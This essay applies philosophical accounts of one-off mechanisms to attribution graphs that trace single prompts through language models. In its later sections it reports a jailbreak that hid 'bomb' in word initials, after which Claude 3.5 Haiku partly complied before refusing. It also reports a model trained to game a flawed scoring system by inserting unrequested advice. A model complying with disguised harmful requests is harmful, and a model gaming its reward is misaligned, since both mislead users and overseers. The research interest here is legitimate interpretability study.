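Machamer, Darden and Craver's 2000 definition of mechanisms required "regular changes", which they explained as meaning that mechanisms work in the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part. Some readers took this to rule out mechanisms that work only once. The 2015 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms rejects that reading and suggests a counterfactual one, that the mechanism would probably produce the same result if all the conditions were the same again. The accident that killed Barthes would presumably meet this requirement, since the same truck moving at the same speed would injure him again. A mechanism that usually fails would not meet it, even if it had operated millions of times.

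Bogen (2005), in *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations*, challenges the traditional idea that regularities, actual or counterfactual, are essential to causation. His example is neurotransmitter release, which fails more often than it works and so counts against requiring mechanisms to work for the most part. A defender of regularity can insist that a complete description would reveal a regularity in every successful release. Bogen calls this "an article of faith", because the evidence does not rule out causes that operate irregularly. DesAutels, who accepts mechanisms that work with some probability, later argued that this probability is a propensity, a tendency of the mechanism itself, rather than its frequency of success. A mechanism that operates only once could have such a propensity, though its frequency of success would not be informative.

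Andersen (2011) gives a broader version of the requirement in *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*. She classifies the kinds of regularity a mechanism can have and where in the mechanism they occur. In her view, regularity matters because it lets us pick out a mechanism from the other causal processes around it, and because scientific explanations rely on generalizations that only regular mechanisms can support. In a 2012 paper, she added that neuroscientists are not trying to explain what happens when a single neuron fires once.

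According to Krickel, that paper counts a mechanism that often fails as regular if one can identify what interfered each time it failed, or if it succeeds in a consistent percentage of cases. Krickel objects that scientists often accept a mechanism without knowing why it fails, and that the probability of release at a single nerve terminal can change over time. A process that never produced the phenomenon would also have a consistent success rate, of zero. Any minimum above zero would be arbitrary.

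Krickel's own proposal replaces the minimum with a comparison. Let n(A → B) be the number of cases in which an instance of mechanism type A brings about an instance of phenomenon type B. Then A explains B if at least one of the following holds:

n(A → B) > n(A → B\*) for every other phenomenon type B\*

n(A → B) > n(A\* → B) for every other mechanism type A\*

Cancer meets the second condition but not the first. Cells with damaged DNA usually do not go on to form a cancer, and most instances of the mechanism end in occult cancer. But no other type of mechanism produces cancer more often. The usual mechanism of neurotransmitter release also meets the second condition, although a bolt of lightning or a scientist's manipulation can cause release too. Even if one-off causes like these were together responsible for most releases, each would belong to a different type, so the usual mechanism would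 still cause more releases than any other type.

The two inequalities are not sufficient for regularity, because a sequence that had occurred only once could satisfy them with one instance against zero. Krickel therefore needs her separate assumption that a regular sequence has more than one actual instance. Her account concerns general explanation, and she leaves open whether one-off chains are mechanisms. Andersen's arguments are also mainly about general explanation. Neither gives a reason to think that a one-off mechanism cannot explain the one event it produced.

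### Whether a chain of mechanisms is a mechanism

The philosopher of social science Daniel Little (2018), in *Mechanisms, singular and general*, would not call such a chain a mechanism. He imagines a storm in which a heavy gust hits a building crane, the operator tries to adjust its extension, small failures spread through the structure, and the crane collapses. Little accepts that each step can be explained causally by repeatable mechanisms, such as the way twisting weakens a steel frame. But he calls the whole series a causal sequence, because gusts do not usually bring down cranes and this series of steps is nearly unique. In some nuclear reactor accidents, a valve sticks, the reactor loses coolant and the fuel overheats. Little counts that whole series as a mechanism because it has occurred in a range of accidents.

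Little and Glennan agree about almost everything that happened to the crane. Both find generality in the individual links but not in the whole sequence. Much of their disagreement is about the word "mechanism", which has five separate senses in contemporary philosophy of science, according to Andersen's *A field guide to mechanisms*. Still, one reason to prefer Glennan's usage is that a list of the separate links leaves out their organization. Little himself says that the crane might have survived if the operator had acted a few minutes earlier or later. That timing belongs to the whole sequence, and an explanation that omitted it would not explain the collapse. The risk in Glennan's usage is that people tend to expect a "mechanism" to happen again.

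Ereshefsky and Turner raise a different doubt, about whether a chain of causes is always enough for a historical explanation. In their example, Ada runs for a train and catches it. Her shopping bag reminds another passenger, Benson, that he needs groceries. He gets off at the next stop and picks out some apples. Cecilia sees him do this and buys some too. They think this account lists events in order but does not really explain why Cecilia bought apples. In their view, a historical narrative needs a central subject that persists through the events and a direction in which those events lead. Their example is the Hawaiian Islands, which formed one after another as the Pacific plate moved over a hot spot in the earth's mantle.

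They are criticizing the work of John Beatty and Eric Desjardins, but Glennan's conditions do not require a central subject either, though the story of Barthes happens to have one. Glennan could answer that the links in Ada's story are too weak, because shopping bags do not reliably send strangers to the grocer's. With stronger links, the story would still lack a subject and a direction, but it would be harder to deny that it described how Cecilia came to buy the apples. The objection seems to be about what makes a narrative historical rather than whether a mechanism produced the event.

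### Criticism from the philosophy of history

In *Dust in the Wind*, Virmajoki thinks Glennan's approach is essentially right for the most complex historical processes but doubts that it covers historical explanation in general. One objection is that a condition saying the parts *may* have come together by chance excludes nothing. Virmajoki would leave it to historians to find out whether they did. In a 2014 restatement, Glennan drops the "may", so that the organization of an ephemeral mechanism *is* the result of chance or outside factors. This version excludes some cases, but the plot to kill Barthes then qualifies as an ephemeral mechanism only if we count the plotters as an outside factor.

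Virmajoki also asks what makes a generalization causal. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm, and if the reading had dropped, a storm would have followed, but the barometer does not cause the storm. Glennan can exclude this case by requiring that his generalizations hold under intervention, since moving the needle does not start a storm. But then he has taken the notion of causal relevance from the theory of interventions. Virmajoki concludes that mechanisms cannot explain causal relevance, because we need that notion before we can describe a mechanism.

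In other examples, the cause does not seem to be a part of anything. In the summer of 1944 the Red Army pushed into Finland because the Finnish army lacked the resources to stop it. A lack of resources is not an object, so it cannot interact with anything. Glennan's distinction between producing an effect and making a difference to it partly answers this problem. The fighting produced the advance, and the lack of resources made a difference to it, like the driver's failure to brake. The lack of resources can still help explain the advance, but a description of the interacting parts can leave out the fact that a historian most wants to know.

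Virmajoki's hardest case is an air raid that destroys a city. If the planes that flew the mission had not been available, headquarters would have sent others, with the same result, so the particular planes made no difference to whether the city was destroyed. We can leave them out and describe a well-supplied army attacking a target, but armies have carried out that kind of operation many times. The planners also thought of the raid as an operation of that kind, and if everything went according to plan, it is hard to see how it could fail to be one. The crash of 2008 raises the same problem. If it was an instance of a speculative bubble, it belonged to a multiply realized type, and by Glennan's definition the mechanism behind it was not ephemeral.

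### Kinds of mechanism

Glennan's later work suggests a reply to this objection, which his definition of ephemeral mechanisms does not answer. His general definition of a mechanism became less demanding. In 1996 he required a complex system whose parts interact according to direct causal laws, and in 2002 he replaced the laws with change-relating generalizations. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry reports that by his 2017 book he had adopted the minimal definition that most philosophers now accept. That definition mentions neither systems nor regularity, so a one-off mechanism no longer needs a separate definition.

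In the chapter *Mechanisms, Models, and Kinds* of *The New Mechanical Philosophy*, Glennan explains how particular mechanisms form kinds. He holds that mechanisms are particulars, whereas scientists need abstract, general representations. He proposes that two things are of the same kind to the extent that the same model can represent both. He calls this view weakly realist. The similarities between the things are real, but a kind has no essence and does not exist apart from its instances. Since more than one model can represent the same thing, everything belongs to several kinds.

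On this account, whether a mechanism belongs to a multiply realized type depends on the model. A model of speculative bubbles fits the crash of 2008, the dot-com bubble and the trade in Mississippi Company shares, but if it includes the decision about Lehman Brothers, it fits only the crash of 2008. Even the death of Barthes looks less unusual if we describe it as a collision between a pedestrian and a vehicle, which is roughly the description Glennan used to explain the last link. This resolves the contradiction Virmajoki found, because the same mechanism can be one of many under one model and unique under another. But it no longer makes sense to call a mechanism ephemeral without saying how much detail the model includes.

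Krickel's comparison depends on the same choice, because counting the instances of a type requires deciding what belongs to it. She asks whether two mechanisms are of one type if one has a part the other lacks, and how detailed the description of a type should be. Producing the same phenomenon is not enough to make two mechanisms one type, because then no phenomenon could have two types of mechanism. Insects see with compound eyes made of many small units called ommatidia, while other animals see without them. Krickel treats these as different types of mechanism, although both produce vision.

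## How the computation on one prompt is traced

To describe the token mechanism behind one output, a researcher has to decide what the mechanism's parts are. Ameisen and colleagues used the features of a sparse coding model as the parts, and calculated how strongly the features active on a prompt affected one another and the output. They developed the method on 18L, the 18-layer research model that wrote "DAG", and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The resulting graphs describe a modified copy of the network, so how well a graph explains an output depends on how closely the copy resembles the original.

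### Replacing the MLP blocks

MLP blocks are hard to trace because they are nonlinear. The effect of one input depends on the others, so the output does not divide neatly into a share for each input. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by training a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is a sparse coding model that takes an MLP block's input and predicts its output. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

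At a given layer and position, the feature activations are

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

where x is the residual stream vector, W_enc is the layer's encoder matrix and a is the list of activations. Each row of the matrix is the encoder vector of one feature, and the feature's input is the inner product of that vector with x. JumpReLU leaves the input unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. An active feature then adds its activation times a decoder vector to the predicted MLP output. It has a separate decoder vector for each layer it contributes to.

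Training reduces the gap between the transcoder's predictions and the true MLP outputs, with a penalty for having many features active. It does not change the language model's weights. The largest transcoder for 18L has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each text token. Its predictions have a normalized error of about 11.5%. Researchers train a transcoder once and can then use it on any prompt.

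Letting features contribute to many layers makes the graphs simpler. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer give a path of length seven that consists entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces all of these to features at the first layer. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce one another, and the cross-layer graph does not show this. If such reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model reached the answer.

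The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the outputs of all the MLP blocks and computes attention as usual. Errors can build up from layer to layer, because the transcoder soon receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. To test the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from a public dataset and kept those where 18L predicted the next text token correctly but with a probability below 80%, which removed the easiest cases. The replacement model's top choice matched 18L's on 50% of these prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match of 98.7% for a small model in the Qwen-3 family, but on prompts from the tasks it was studying. The two figures are not comparable, and neither measures agreement on text in general.

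### Fitting the copy to one prompt

The copy is a poor basis for explaining the original model's outputs because its own outputs differ from them on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a new copy for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its internal values, substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks as before, and then make two further changes.

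One step in the tracing is to hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. (A normalization denominator is a measure of the size of the residual stream vector, and the model divides the vector by it before a block reads it.) Both depend nonlinearly on the residual stream, so fixing them makes every connection between one feature and the next linear. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why they took it from those positions.

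The other change is to add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. If a component of the true output is 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.6, the error term adds the missing 0.4. The local replacement model therefore reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits exactly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that this holds only for the prompt the replacement model was built for, since another prompt would need different error terms.

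This exact match is not evidence that the transcoder has captured the computation. A transcoder whose features were never active would also match the original exactly, because the error terms would supply the whole of every MLP output.

In the local replacement model, the encoder and decoder vectors and the matrices in the attention heads are the same for every prompt, while the feature activations, attention patterns, normalization denominators and error terms are specific to the prompt being traced.

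### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has a node for each active feature at each position, for each text token in the prompt and for each error term. It also has nodes for the likeliest outputs, as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight between the two features in the local replacement model. To find this weight, one adds up all the routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector that do not go through another feature. A route may stay in the residual stream, which carries the signal forward unchanged. It may also go through attention heads. Each head multiplies the signal by the attention between two positions and by a matrix that determines what the head passes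 on. (This matrix is separate from Ω, which helps determine where the head attends.)

The edges into a feature add up to h_t, its input before the threshold:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

where the sum covers text tokens and error terms as well as features. It works because h_t is the inner product of the target's encoder vector with the residual stream, and the residual stream is itself a running sum. The inner product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate inner products, so each contribution to the stream has its own share of h_t. Some of the contributions come from attention heads. With its attention pattern fixed, a head only multiplies earlier vectors by constants and adds the results, so one can divide its output in the same way and assign each share to the feature, text token or error term it came from. If the attention pattern could vary, a change in one source might alter how much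 the head took from all the others, and the shares would no longer be separate.

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path from one feature to another. A residual-direct path stays in the residual stream, an attention-direct path goes through one or more attention heads, and an indirect path goes through other features. In the graph, a single edge combines the residual-direct and attention-direct paths, and an indirect path appears as a series of edges.

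A made-up example shows how an edge depends on the prompt. Suppose that two features are active at the same position. (A residual-direct path cannot connect features at different positions.) The source has an activation of 2.0, and the weight along the residual stream is 0.3. One attention head also connects them, with a weight of 1.5 before we take its attention into account. On one prompt, the head's attention from this position to itself is 0.8, so the edge is

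2.0 × (0.3 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 3.0

On another prompt, the source is just as active and the normalization denominators are the same, but the head draws mostly on earlier positions. Its attention from this position to itself is only 0.1:

2.0 × (0.3 + 0.1 × 1.5) = 0.9

The edge between the same two features is more than three times as strong on one prompt as on the other. If the target had a threshold of 1 and no other inputs, it would be active on the first prompt and inactive on the second, where the edge would not appear in the graph. Only the 0.3 and the 1.5 are the same for both prompts, and the edge of 3.0 shows only the total, not these two values.

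Hanna and Ameisen measured how much indirect paths matter. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model continues with "an". The graph for this prompt contains features for "accountant", a word the model has not yet written. These features might promote "an" directly or by activating other features that promote an article. Hanna and Ameisen changed the activations of such features in many similar sentences while holding all other features fixed, which blocks the indirect paths. With those paths blocked, the effect on the choice of article was much weaker, so direct effects alone cannot account for the features' influence.

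### The graph of the "DAG" output

On the acronym prompt, 18L gives "DAG" a probability of 99.2%. The graph contains three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry information from each word to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote the word's initial in the right place in the acronym. Those features activate others that promote "DA" and "DAG", which raise the logit of the output. The words also affect the output more weakly through edges that bypass these features and involve only attention heads. Other features activate inside acronyms that start with N. "National" has very little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns.

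They labelled the features by looking at the texts in which each one is active and the text tokens it promotes. A label like "say DAG" can be misleading, because the feature promotes a particular string of letters and isn't specific to acronyms. It is also active just before the last syllable of "Riksdag", the Swedish parliament, and of "Aquadag", a coating. The account also has gaps. One of the "say DA" features gets its two largest inputs from features for "digital" and "analyses", but the third largest comes from an error term, which nobody can interpret.

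The full graph of even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. For example, if a node supplies half of another node's input, and that node supplies a fifth of the output's, the path contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A node's influence on the output is the total strength of all the paths between them. If N is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences of all nodes on one another are

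B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where the first term covers paths of one edge, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. Because of the absolute values, influence measures how much a node matters but not whether it promotes the output or suppresses it.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making these graphs, uses the same thresholds, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as arbitrary. The number of parts the token mechanism appears to have depends partly on these thresholds. For another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the default leaves 55 nodes, while raising the node threshold to 95% leaves 236.

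The last step is to combine features into groups, called supernodes. The three features active at "Digital" can be grouped because their differences don't matter on this prompt, where only the word's first letter is relevant. On a prompt about digital cameras, the differences might matter, and a researcher might group the features differently. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed, so they grouped the features by hand.

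Annotating one attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Patel and colleagues had a language model do it from short descriptions of the features. In a test with 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found a group of features for the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97 cases. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. Automatic grouping is quicker, but it still reflects a judgement about which differences matter.

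### Suppressing features in the original model

Because the graph describes the local replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. They ran the original once and recorded the output of every MLP block. Then they ran it again and changed those outputs over a chosen range of layers, adding or subtracting what the selected features would have contributed. After the last layer in the range, the MLP blocks ran normally. They kept attention patterns fixed throughout, so the tests cannot detect effects that come from changes in where the heads attend.

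Reversing the activations of the "Group" features lowered the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1% and made "ADA" the most likely output, at 85%. The next most likely were "DAM" and "DAN". All three contain "DA", as expected if "Digital" and "Analytics" contribute independently of "Group".

According to the graph, the "Analytics" features affect the output mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. Suppressing them should therefore have less effect when the range of changed layers extends past layer 13, because fixing the MLP outputs there prevents the intermediate features from responding. In a test, the interventions were most effective in the earlier layers, as predicted.

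In such tests, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost bound to match the graph when attention is fixed, because both come from the same decoder and encoder vectors. Suppose the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the output. Suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, so the more informative test is whether C and the output also change. The "DAG" results include effects of this kind, since suppressing a word's features changed the output several steps later.

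The tests are also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppressed whole groups of features and looked mainly at the direction of the effects. For each group, they reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. They often had to reverse a feature's activation because setting it to zero changed too little. Reversing the single "say A" feature had only a minor effect, and the output clearly responded only when they set the feature to negative five times its original activation. They suspect that these interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

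### Larger tests and the comparison with a Taylor approximation

For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, over the three layers starting at the one the feature reads from. They compared the resulting changes in later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order of size. Part of this agreement presumably comes from direct effects that were almost bound to match. The correlation also covers only the size of effects between features, not their sign, and doesn't mean that 72% of edges are correct. In a related test, a feature's influence was a better predictor of how much suppressing it would change the model's output than its direct edges or its activation.

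They also made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects on the residual stream at later layers. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded at later layers, gradually in direction and much faster in size. Ameisen and colleagues think this may be because the local model's normalization denominators stay fixed when the change is made.

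They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated function with a simpler one that agrees with it near a chosen point. For example, the line 6x − 9 approximates x² near x = 3, where both equal 9. At x = 4 the line gives 15 instead of 16, and at x = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. The local replacement model likewise agrees exactly with the original model on one prompt, and becomes less accurate as interventions move the activations further from their recorded values.

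The comparison makes the local replacement model look slightly better than it is. At x = 3 the line matches both the value and the slope of x², so it correctly predicts the effect of a very small change. Error terms guarantee only that the local replacement model's output matches the original model's on this prompt. Because they are constants, they don't affect how the output responds to changes, and those responses are correct only if the transcoder has learned them. A graph is supposed to show what depends on what, so the responses matter more than the exact match.

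### Attempts to make traces more faithful

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured these responses directly. The Jacobian of an MLP block is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. They compared the Jacobians of MLP blocks with those of transcoders that each imitate a single block. The two matched well only for what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely resemble those of one neuron in the original block. In the later layers of many models, these made up about half or more of the active features. The other features did not match the Jacobian and varied more between training runs.

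If this also holds for cross-layer transcoders, two researchers who trained them separately could produce graphs that explain the same output using partly different features. Both graphs would match the output exactly, so the match could not be used to tell which graph better described the token mechanism.

In the same study, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each block and added a small trained correction. The resulting replacement model matched the original model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. A transcoder can therefore be good at predicting MLP outputs without being equally good at reproducing the model's behaviour, apparently because some of what it learns doesn't affect the model's output. The transcoders were still better at representing specific concepts such as two-word phrases,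 which individual neurons almost never represented.

One proposed remedy is to train transcoders to match the Jacobian as well as the output, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a way to make them learn a procedure more similar to the original model's. Other researchers have tried to raise the replacement score, the fraction of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, which raised the score by 0.04 on 100 prompts compared with giving each layer a fixed number. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that training directly for a higher score gave unstable and noisy results. A higher score means only that less of the graph is unexplained, and it does not test whether the features respond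 to changes as the original model does.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the model's own weights instead of using transcoders. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, and train the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any given input. It should then be possible to remove any combination of the others without spoiling the output. During training, an adversarial procedure looks for the combinations whose removal does the most damage, which is a much harder test than suppressing a few features chosen by hand. The pieces stay the same for every prompt, but the set of necessary ones changes. They found a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than with transcoders under standard training. So far they have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

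A trace that uses neurons is just as specific to its prompt as one that uses transcoder features. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that traces neurons, groups them and describes the groups automatically. The system still treats the model's nonlinear steps as constant multipliers, whose values come from a single input, and does not trace influence through the calculation of attention patterns.

Researchers have also begun to trace attention. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break down attention computations and add them to attribution graphs. Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for interpretability tools, now offers graphs that include them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. In ten graphs from GPT-2, this reduced the number of heads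 needed to account for 90% of an edge by a factor of 3.4 on average. Such edges are easier to understand, but they belong to the retrained model, which may compute its outputs differently from the original.

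## What a trace of one prompt explains

Glennan devised his definition of an ephemeral mechanism for events such as accidents, battles and market crashes, and he did not discuss neural networks. But an attribution graph resembles a narrative of such an event, because it begins with the circumstances of one occasion and follows a series of interactions to one outcome. Applying his three conditions to such a graph can show what kind of explanation it offers.

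### Whether an edge is a generalization

Glennan requires the parts of an ephemeral mechanism to interact according to direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations. The value of an edge is only the amount that one feature contributed to another's input on one run. In the made-up example of two features connected by an attention head, the source had an activation of 2.0 and contributed 3.0. The weight of 1.5 gives the change-relating generalization that if the source's activation rises by 1, the target's input rises by 1.5. This generalization is direct if only features count as parts, but if attention heads also count, many edges have a third part in the middle.

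Invariance is harder to establish. Inside the local replacement model, the weight between two features stays the same however much the source feature changes, because everything nonlinear between them is held constant. In the original model, the predicted effects diverge from the real ones, especially at later layers. But Glennan requires a generalization to hold only under some range of changes, as a general's order moves a regiment only while the chain of command works. The width of that range matters, and it depends on how precise the generalization is. The exact amounts in a graph seem reliable only for small changes and nearby layers. The rougher claim that the "Digital" features promote the "say DA" features held even when Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations.

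Substituting a different input can test a link over a wider range. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote the answer. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found on a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". In some other substitutions, where the new features did not represent a US state, they had to activate those features more strongly to change the answer. So there seems to be a generalization about states and their capitals, with a limited range. It doesn't belong to any single edge, though, because the edge from Texas to "Austin" is different from the one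 from California to "Sacramento".

The weight of 1.5 also includes the attention from one prompt. When the head's attention fell from 0.8 to 0.1 in the example, the weight fell to 0.45. One might conclude that a weight that holds for a single prompt is not a generalization at all. But both values come from the same formula:

w = 0.3 + 1.5α

where α is the head's attention from the position to itself. If the normalization denominators are the same, the formula holds on every prompt, and the weight in the graph is what it gives for one prompt's α. Glennan accepts that counterfactuals depend on background conditions, such as the water supply to his toilet, and we can treat α as a condition of this kind.

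This works only if α stays fixed when the source changes. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked Haiku how to make one. Haiku began to comply, but after one sentence it wrote "However" and declined to give details. The graph traced "However" partly to features that are active where a new sentence begins. With attention patterns fixed, setting these features to zero mostly stopped Haiku from writing "However", and it refused directly instead. When the attention patterns could change too, the same intervention made Haiku keep complying.

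In this case, the graph's prediction was correct for a model with fixed attention but wrong for Haiku. The graph also lacks the modularity that Glennan requires of a causal model, because the intervention changed the attention weights, which are coefficients in the other equations. A better model would make attention a variable with its own equation.

An attribution graph may therefore contain some edges that satisfy Glennan's requirement and others that do not. The only way to distinguish them is to intervene on the original model and let attention change.

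### The prompt as an outside factor

Glennan also says that chance or outside factors may have produced the configuration of an ephemeral mechanism's parts. For a language model, the obvious outside factor is the prompt. Nothing in 18L explains why somebody put "Digital" next to "Analytics", just as the laundry truck doesn't explain why Barthes had been at lunch with Mitterrand.

An attribution graph passes this test easily. It is less clear that it passes Glennan's stricter 2014 version, which drops the "may", because the prompt alone does not determine the configuration. The model's trained weights also shape it, so another model with different weights would respond to the same words with different features and attention patterns. Nothing comparable to those weights brought Barthes and the truck together.

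The network's activity also determines part of the configuration during the run. A head's attention pattern depends on the residual stream at each position, and so on what earlier layers added to it. An attribution graph omits this dependence because it holds the attention patterns fixed. A history of Antietam would have the same gap if it gave every division's position but not the orders that sent it there.

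Chance usually enters only after the trace ends, when a separate procedure picks a text token, often at random, using the probabilities the network computed. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restricts the field to explanations of the network and excludes the sampling method. On this view, a trace explains why a text token was likely, but not why the procedure picked it. The difference hardly matters for "DAG", which had a probability of 99.2%, but it can matter a great deal when the picked token was less likely.

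Lindsey and colleagues give an example from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to please a flawed scoring system. A user asked it for top law schools, and the researchers sampled 50 continuations from the same point near the end of the answer. In 42% of them, the model told the user to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it encouraged the user to vote. The graph contains features that promote each of these, but it can't explain why a particular sample mentioned the emergency services and not voting.

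The trace explains very little about any one of these samples by Glennan's standard, which is that a narrative should show its outcome to be necessary. It explains more if a cause only has to make a difference to the outcome. When the researchers suppressed the features related to the scoring system, the share of continuations that mentioned the emergency services fell to 6%, and the share about voting fell to zero.

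### A brief run on lasting weights

Finally, the configuration has to be short-lived and unstable, and must not belong to a multiply realized type. The activations behind one text token exist for a fraction of a second, but the weights last as long as anyone keeps a copy of them. A researcher can also run the same prompt again, whereas nobody can repeat Barthes's accident. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that observations of a network are exact and experiments on it are perfectly reproducible.

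If rerunning a prompt were enough to make a configuration a recurring type, every configuration could qualify, and the label would not distinguish one output from another. Yet running the acronym prompt twice would meet Krickel's requirement of more than one actual instance. Glennan called Barthes's accident fragile because slightly different timing would have saved him. The comparable test for a language model is to change the prompt slightly and check whether the same configuration occurs.

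Changing one word had opposite results in two of Lindsey and colleagues' cases. When they replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland", the new graph had the same structure, with California where Texas had been. In the prompt that hid the word "bomb", replacing "Mustard" with "Metabolism" left the initials unchanged but made Haiku likely to refuse at a point where it had refused only about 5% of the time with the original wording. Haiku's compliance with the original prompt resembles the accident, since an apparently irrelevant detail helped decide the outcome. The researchers could not have learned either result from the original graphs and had to try another prompt. Whether a configuration belongs to a recurring type is therefore an empirical question that a single trace leaves open.

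### Three ways to read a graph

On the narrowest reading, the graph describes an ephemeral mechanism, one that explains why this output followed this prompt and implies nothing about other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues come close to this reading when they call their case studies "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but do not guarantee it. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successful cases. Cases selected this way can still show that a mechanism occurred, but they would badly distort an estimate of how often it occurs.

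A more ambitious reading is that the graph records one operation of a stable mechanism. Glennan describes the firing of a neuron this way, as the operation of a synaptic mechanism that works many times. The graph would then explain the output by showing that it came from a mechanism that also produces other outputs. This is trivially true of the whole network, which is a stable mechanism that produces all of its outputs. An informative claim has to identify a smaller mechanism, such as one for completing acronyms, and specify how it would respond to other inputs. One graph is weak evidence for such a claim because it omits parts that were not needed on this occasion, just as watching a toilet flush once does not show what the overflow pipe is for.

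One can also read the graph as showing stable parts in a one-off configuration. The features and attention heads exist before and after the model processes the prompt, and only their combination is new. This is close to what Glennan meant by an ephemeral mechanism. He counts the truck and Barthes as parts because each is an object whose properties are generally stable when nothing interferes. Unlike the narrowest reading, this one implies that what a researcher learns about the parts on one prompt may apply on another, because the parts persist.

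*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such reuse. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads is more active in the first case and another set in the second. The same heads also appeared to distinguish the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23. The color and arithmetic prompts have little in common, but Haiku seems to use some of the same heads in both to check whether two things fit together.

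However, a part can persist across prompts without keeping the same role. Kamath and colleagues label each head by what it does on the prompt they are studying, and do not expect it to do only that across a wider range of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for investigating attention heads, following earlier tools that show how a feature or neuron behaves across many texts. Researchers need evidence from many texts before they can treat a label from one graph as a description of the head.

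For most graphs, it seems safest to start by assuming that the parts are stable and their configuration is one-off. The parts are stable because the vectors that define a feature and the matrices that define a head are the same on every prompt. Whether the configuration also recurs can stay an open question until someone has checked other prompts.

### Individual features or groups

The choice between these readings depends on how finely we describe the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. The features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder got larger. At the level of individual features, "during" has different mechanisms on different prompts, but if we put the features into a single "say during" group, that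 group is active on all twelve.

Glennan makes the same point about the First World War. The "DAG" output also looks unique when the graph lists every feature, but much less so when the features are grouped into parts such as "say DAG".

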